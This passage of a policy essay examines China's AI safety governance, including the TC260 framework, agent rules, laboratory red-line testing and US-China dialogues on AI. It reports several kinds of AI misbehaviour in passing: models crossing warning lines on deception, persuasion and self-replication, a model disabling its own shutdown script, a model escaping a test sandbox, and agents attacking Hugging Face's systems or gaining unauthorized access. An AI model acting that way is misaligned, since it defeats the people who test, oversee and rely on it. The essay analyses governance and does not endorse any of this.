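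The suspicion of containment also appears in the framework. Clause 2.1.4(c) says that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and cut off the supply of chips, software and services. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, calls this the most notable clause in version 3.0, but version 1.0 contained nearly the same one. The committee has thus classified both American export controls and runaway AI as risks to *anquan* for two years, and its warnings about runaway AI have become more detailed in that time.

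### What the rules require

None of the three versions is binding. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said that companies do not have to follow version 3.0, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them. A Chinese company that depends on regulators' goodwill may treat it almost as a rule, though outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens.

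The voluntary status matters most for the more ambitious clauses. In 2024 TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but did not specify it. The proposal resembles the testing threshold Amodei proposed in June 2026. The committee also wanted companies to report safety incidents promptly to the authorities, and the authorities to hold emergency drills.

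Regulators have since written more specific rules for AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Under the policy, developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The policy came out two months before the attack on Hugging Face and four months before Amodei's essay, so neither can have prompted it.

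The mandatory national standard on agent safety, which officials were still drafting in September, would go further. Most Chinese technical standards are recommendations, but the law requires companies to comply with mandatory ones. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told the press that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. It would address part of the danger Amodei describes if it made developers prove they can interrupt an agent under attack, but not if it mainly required them to keep logs.

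Version 3.0 gives some idea of what officials might include. According to OhmyNews, an appendix recommends giving every agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, getting human approval for high-risk operations, and cancelling an agent's credentials when it is retired. Several of these measures are ordinary computer security, but they would still limit the damage from an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

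Officials admit that their checks are incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in the same report that China urgently needed routine professional tests to find contaminated training data and hidden back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Without such tests, even a strict standard would depend largely on what companies said about themselves.

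### Companies, laboratories and the safety association

The 17 Chinese companies that signed the December 2024 pledge promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. They named no result that would make them delay or withdraw a model, and nobody outside the companies could enforce the promises. American companies' commitments are also weak in this respect, since Anthropic attached conditions to its promise to pause in February 2026.

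Zhipu had made a more demanding promise in May 2024, when it was the only company from mainland China to sign commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and, by the next summit in February 2025, to publish their plans for staying below them. Zhipu does not appear to have met that deadline, though several Western signatories did. But it was willing to make a joint promise with the American companies whose motives some Chinese critics suspect.

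The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most systematic testing. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI sets yellow lines for early warning and red lines for unacceptable danger. In July 2025 the laboratory reported results for Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI research without human control.

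No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line on persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it on deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed it on biological and chemical weapons. These results are more than a year old and do not cover the models of late 2026. The laboratory has no authority to stop another company from releasing a model that crosses a red line. Still, it tests for the dangers that American safety researchers worry about, so distrust of American motives has not kept those dangers off the Chinese research agenda.

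The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and state think tanks, several of which were already doing safety work. It does not license models or require anything of developers. The American and British institutes it is meant to match have their own staff to test models, while the association relies on its members to do so. Its launch is therefore weak evidence of new testing.

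### Official talks

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, to discuss the dangers it posed to both countries. The White House reported that its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI. No second round followed before President Biden left office.

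Even so, Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls had been in force for two years by then, and China had always objected to them. The agreement was narrow and required little of either government, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no inspections. But it does show that China can accept a joint limit while resenting American chip policy.

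Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying this was the first AI dialogue under that mechanism. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The ministry used the same words about talks on farm products two months later, so they don't show what the delegations said about AI.

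After Xi met Trump in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would call for its use, or what each side would have to share.

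Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by 25 November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of the dialogue as already established. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But he said they were still "establishing" the incident channel. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that he expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

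The presidents did discuss AI there on 19 November, which may be the exchange the White House had in mind. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. The meeting seems to have produced no joint text on AI.

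The trade talks moved faster. Officials held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times. News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board's farm group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November and that the Chinese commerce ministry announced the meeting a day later. Since the ministry publicizes such meetings so quickly, its silence about AI suggests that officials had not held a formal round of AI talks. But they may have met without announcing it, because security talks are more sensitive than farm talks.

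### Track II dialogues

Track II dialogues are talks between people who hold no office but have access to their governments. They can continue when officials are not speaking to each other, and participants can explore ideas without committing their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security centre have run one on AI and security since 2019. They worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, a useful first step because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The scientists' meetings that produced the "red lines" of 2024 were also Track II dialogues.

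The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions twice in Geneva in 2023. The chip controls were already in place by then and Anthropic already worried about authoritarian governments, so the Chinese participants had grounds for suspicion, but they came anyway. They may be less willing now that Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of theft and Amodei has asked for a wider American lead, but no published record shows that they have stopped.

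### Whether Beijing thinks the talks are a way to measure its AI

Chinese officials may be cautious partly because they fear that American negotiators would use safety talks to find out how good Chinese AI is. The fear is plausible, since explaining how a model failed a safety test also reveals something about what it can do. But no Chinese official seems to have made this accusation publicly, and there is no reliable evidence that the leadership believes it.

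The indirect evidence that suspicion has held China back is weak. The head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Beijing might have sent a diplomat to avoid giving away technical information, or because it saw the talks as diplomacy. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Washington also has secrets to protect, and Triolo does not say that Beijing regards the talks as a trap.

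China would have some grounds for the fear. The US government has published estimates of how far Chinese models are behind American ones, and a cabinet secretary presented one of its reports as a comparison with an "adversary". But American officials made those estimates without Beijing's help, because the companies had released the models. They would learn something new from talks only about unreleased models or incidents that a company had kept quiet. If the fear is real, it should make China reluctant to discuss those subjects but matter much less for an exchange of testing methods.

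### Accepting the risk or borrowing the language

China may accept that AI is dangerous while distrusting the Americans who say so. The foreign ministry's answers in September fit this explanation well. On 14 September its spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned fearmongering. Asked the next day about the American AI industry's warnings, he said it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he cites version 3.0 as an example of what China is doing. He added that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, which rejects American leadership without denying the danger.

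China may also have adopted the language of AI risk because appearing responsible helps a government that wants the United Nations to lead on AI and Washington to have less say. TC260 issued the first two versions of its framework to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it has published all three versions in English as well as Chinese. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that an official at the national computer emergency centre expected version 2.0 to advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and spread the benefits of technology around the world.

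China also has domestic reasons to regulate AI, and they would apply even if no one in Beijing worried about human extinction. Several Chinese agencies compete over AI policy, and a cybersecurity regulator that describes a new danger can argue for more staff and authority. Rules on AI agents also help the state see what companies and citizens are doing with them.

Both explanations predict that Chinese leaders will say AI must remain under human control, so Xi's repetition of the phrase does little to decide between them. Technical detail is more informative, because a committee that only wanted to impress foreigners had no need to explain how a model might disable its own shutdown script, or to write an appendix on cancelling an agent's credentials. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, raised the same problem on 1 September, calling for particular vigilance about frontier models that break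 out of sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems, according to Outlook India.

The best evidence that China is acting on the warnings would be a safety rule that cost Chinese companies money or time. The mandatory agent standard could become one. Until it takes effect, the evidence supports only the conclusion that Chinese regulators believe today's agents can get out of control, and that the regulators are preparing for it. They have written warnings and principles about the more distant danger of an AI seizing power, but few measures against it. The committee still calls promoting innovation its "first priority", and the laws in force mainly deal with content, data and fraud.

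Different priorities may explain part of the gap. Tse says Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 covers the disasters that worry American legislators, along with illegal information, threats to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. Officials with so many risks to handle may neglect the least familiar ones even if they trust the people who warned about them.

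### What suspicion can block

Suspicion is most likely to prevent a joint limit on the speed or power of frontier AI. China would have to believe that the United States was also complying, and that the limit wasn't simply a way to preserve the American lead. Amodei's version of the limit would give Chinese officials good reason to doubt the second, because he wants to widen the lead first. The new American chip rules of 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, will not have reassured them.

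But a joint limit would face other obstacles even if China had no suspicions. Trump opposes global rules. VOA quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief gives China a reason to reject a freeze, whoever proposes it. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

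Suspicion probably also makes it hard for the two governments to test unreleased models together, since each would have to show the other its most advanced work. But they can test released models separately. The Straits Times reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test sandbox at the British government's AI Security Institute, which needed no treaty with China to run the test. After the July attack, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse what OpenAI's agents had done, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Open weights let people cooperate in this way even when their governments distrust each other.

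Reporting incidents to each other is harder, because a government that admits an accident gives its rival information about its technology and a chance to embarrass it. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. China could require its companies to report incidents without waiting for such an agreement.

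The two governments may agree most easily on a threshold for the worst accidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* counts damage of at least billions of dollars as catastrophic, which it finds consistent with both the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and the definition in a California law. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests a lower threshold, with one government telling the other whenever an agent gained unauthorized access to computers in either country.

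The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so it would probably fall below Chan's threshold, although a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would meet Triolo's. The lower threshold would give the governments more warning, because small failures tend to come before large ones. But they would have to admit to many more failures, which would require more trust. If suspicion leads them to choose the higher threshold, they will use the channel to report an accident only after it has become a disaster.
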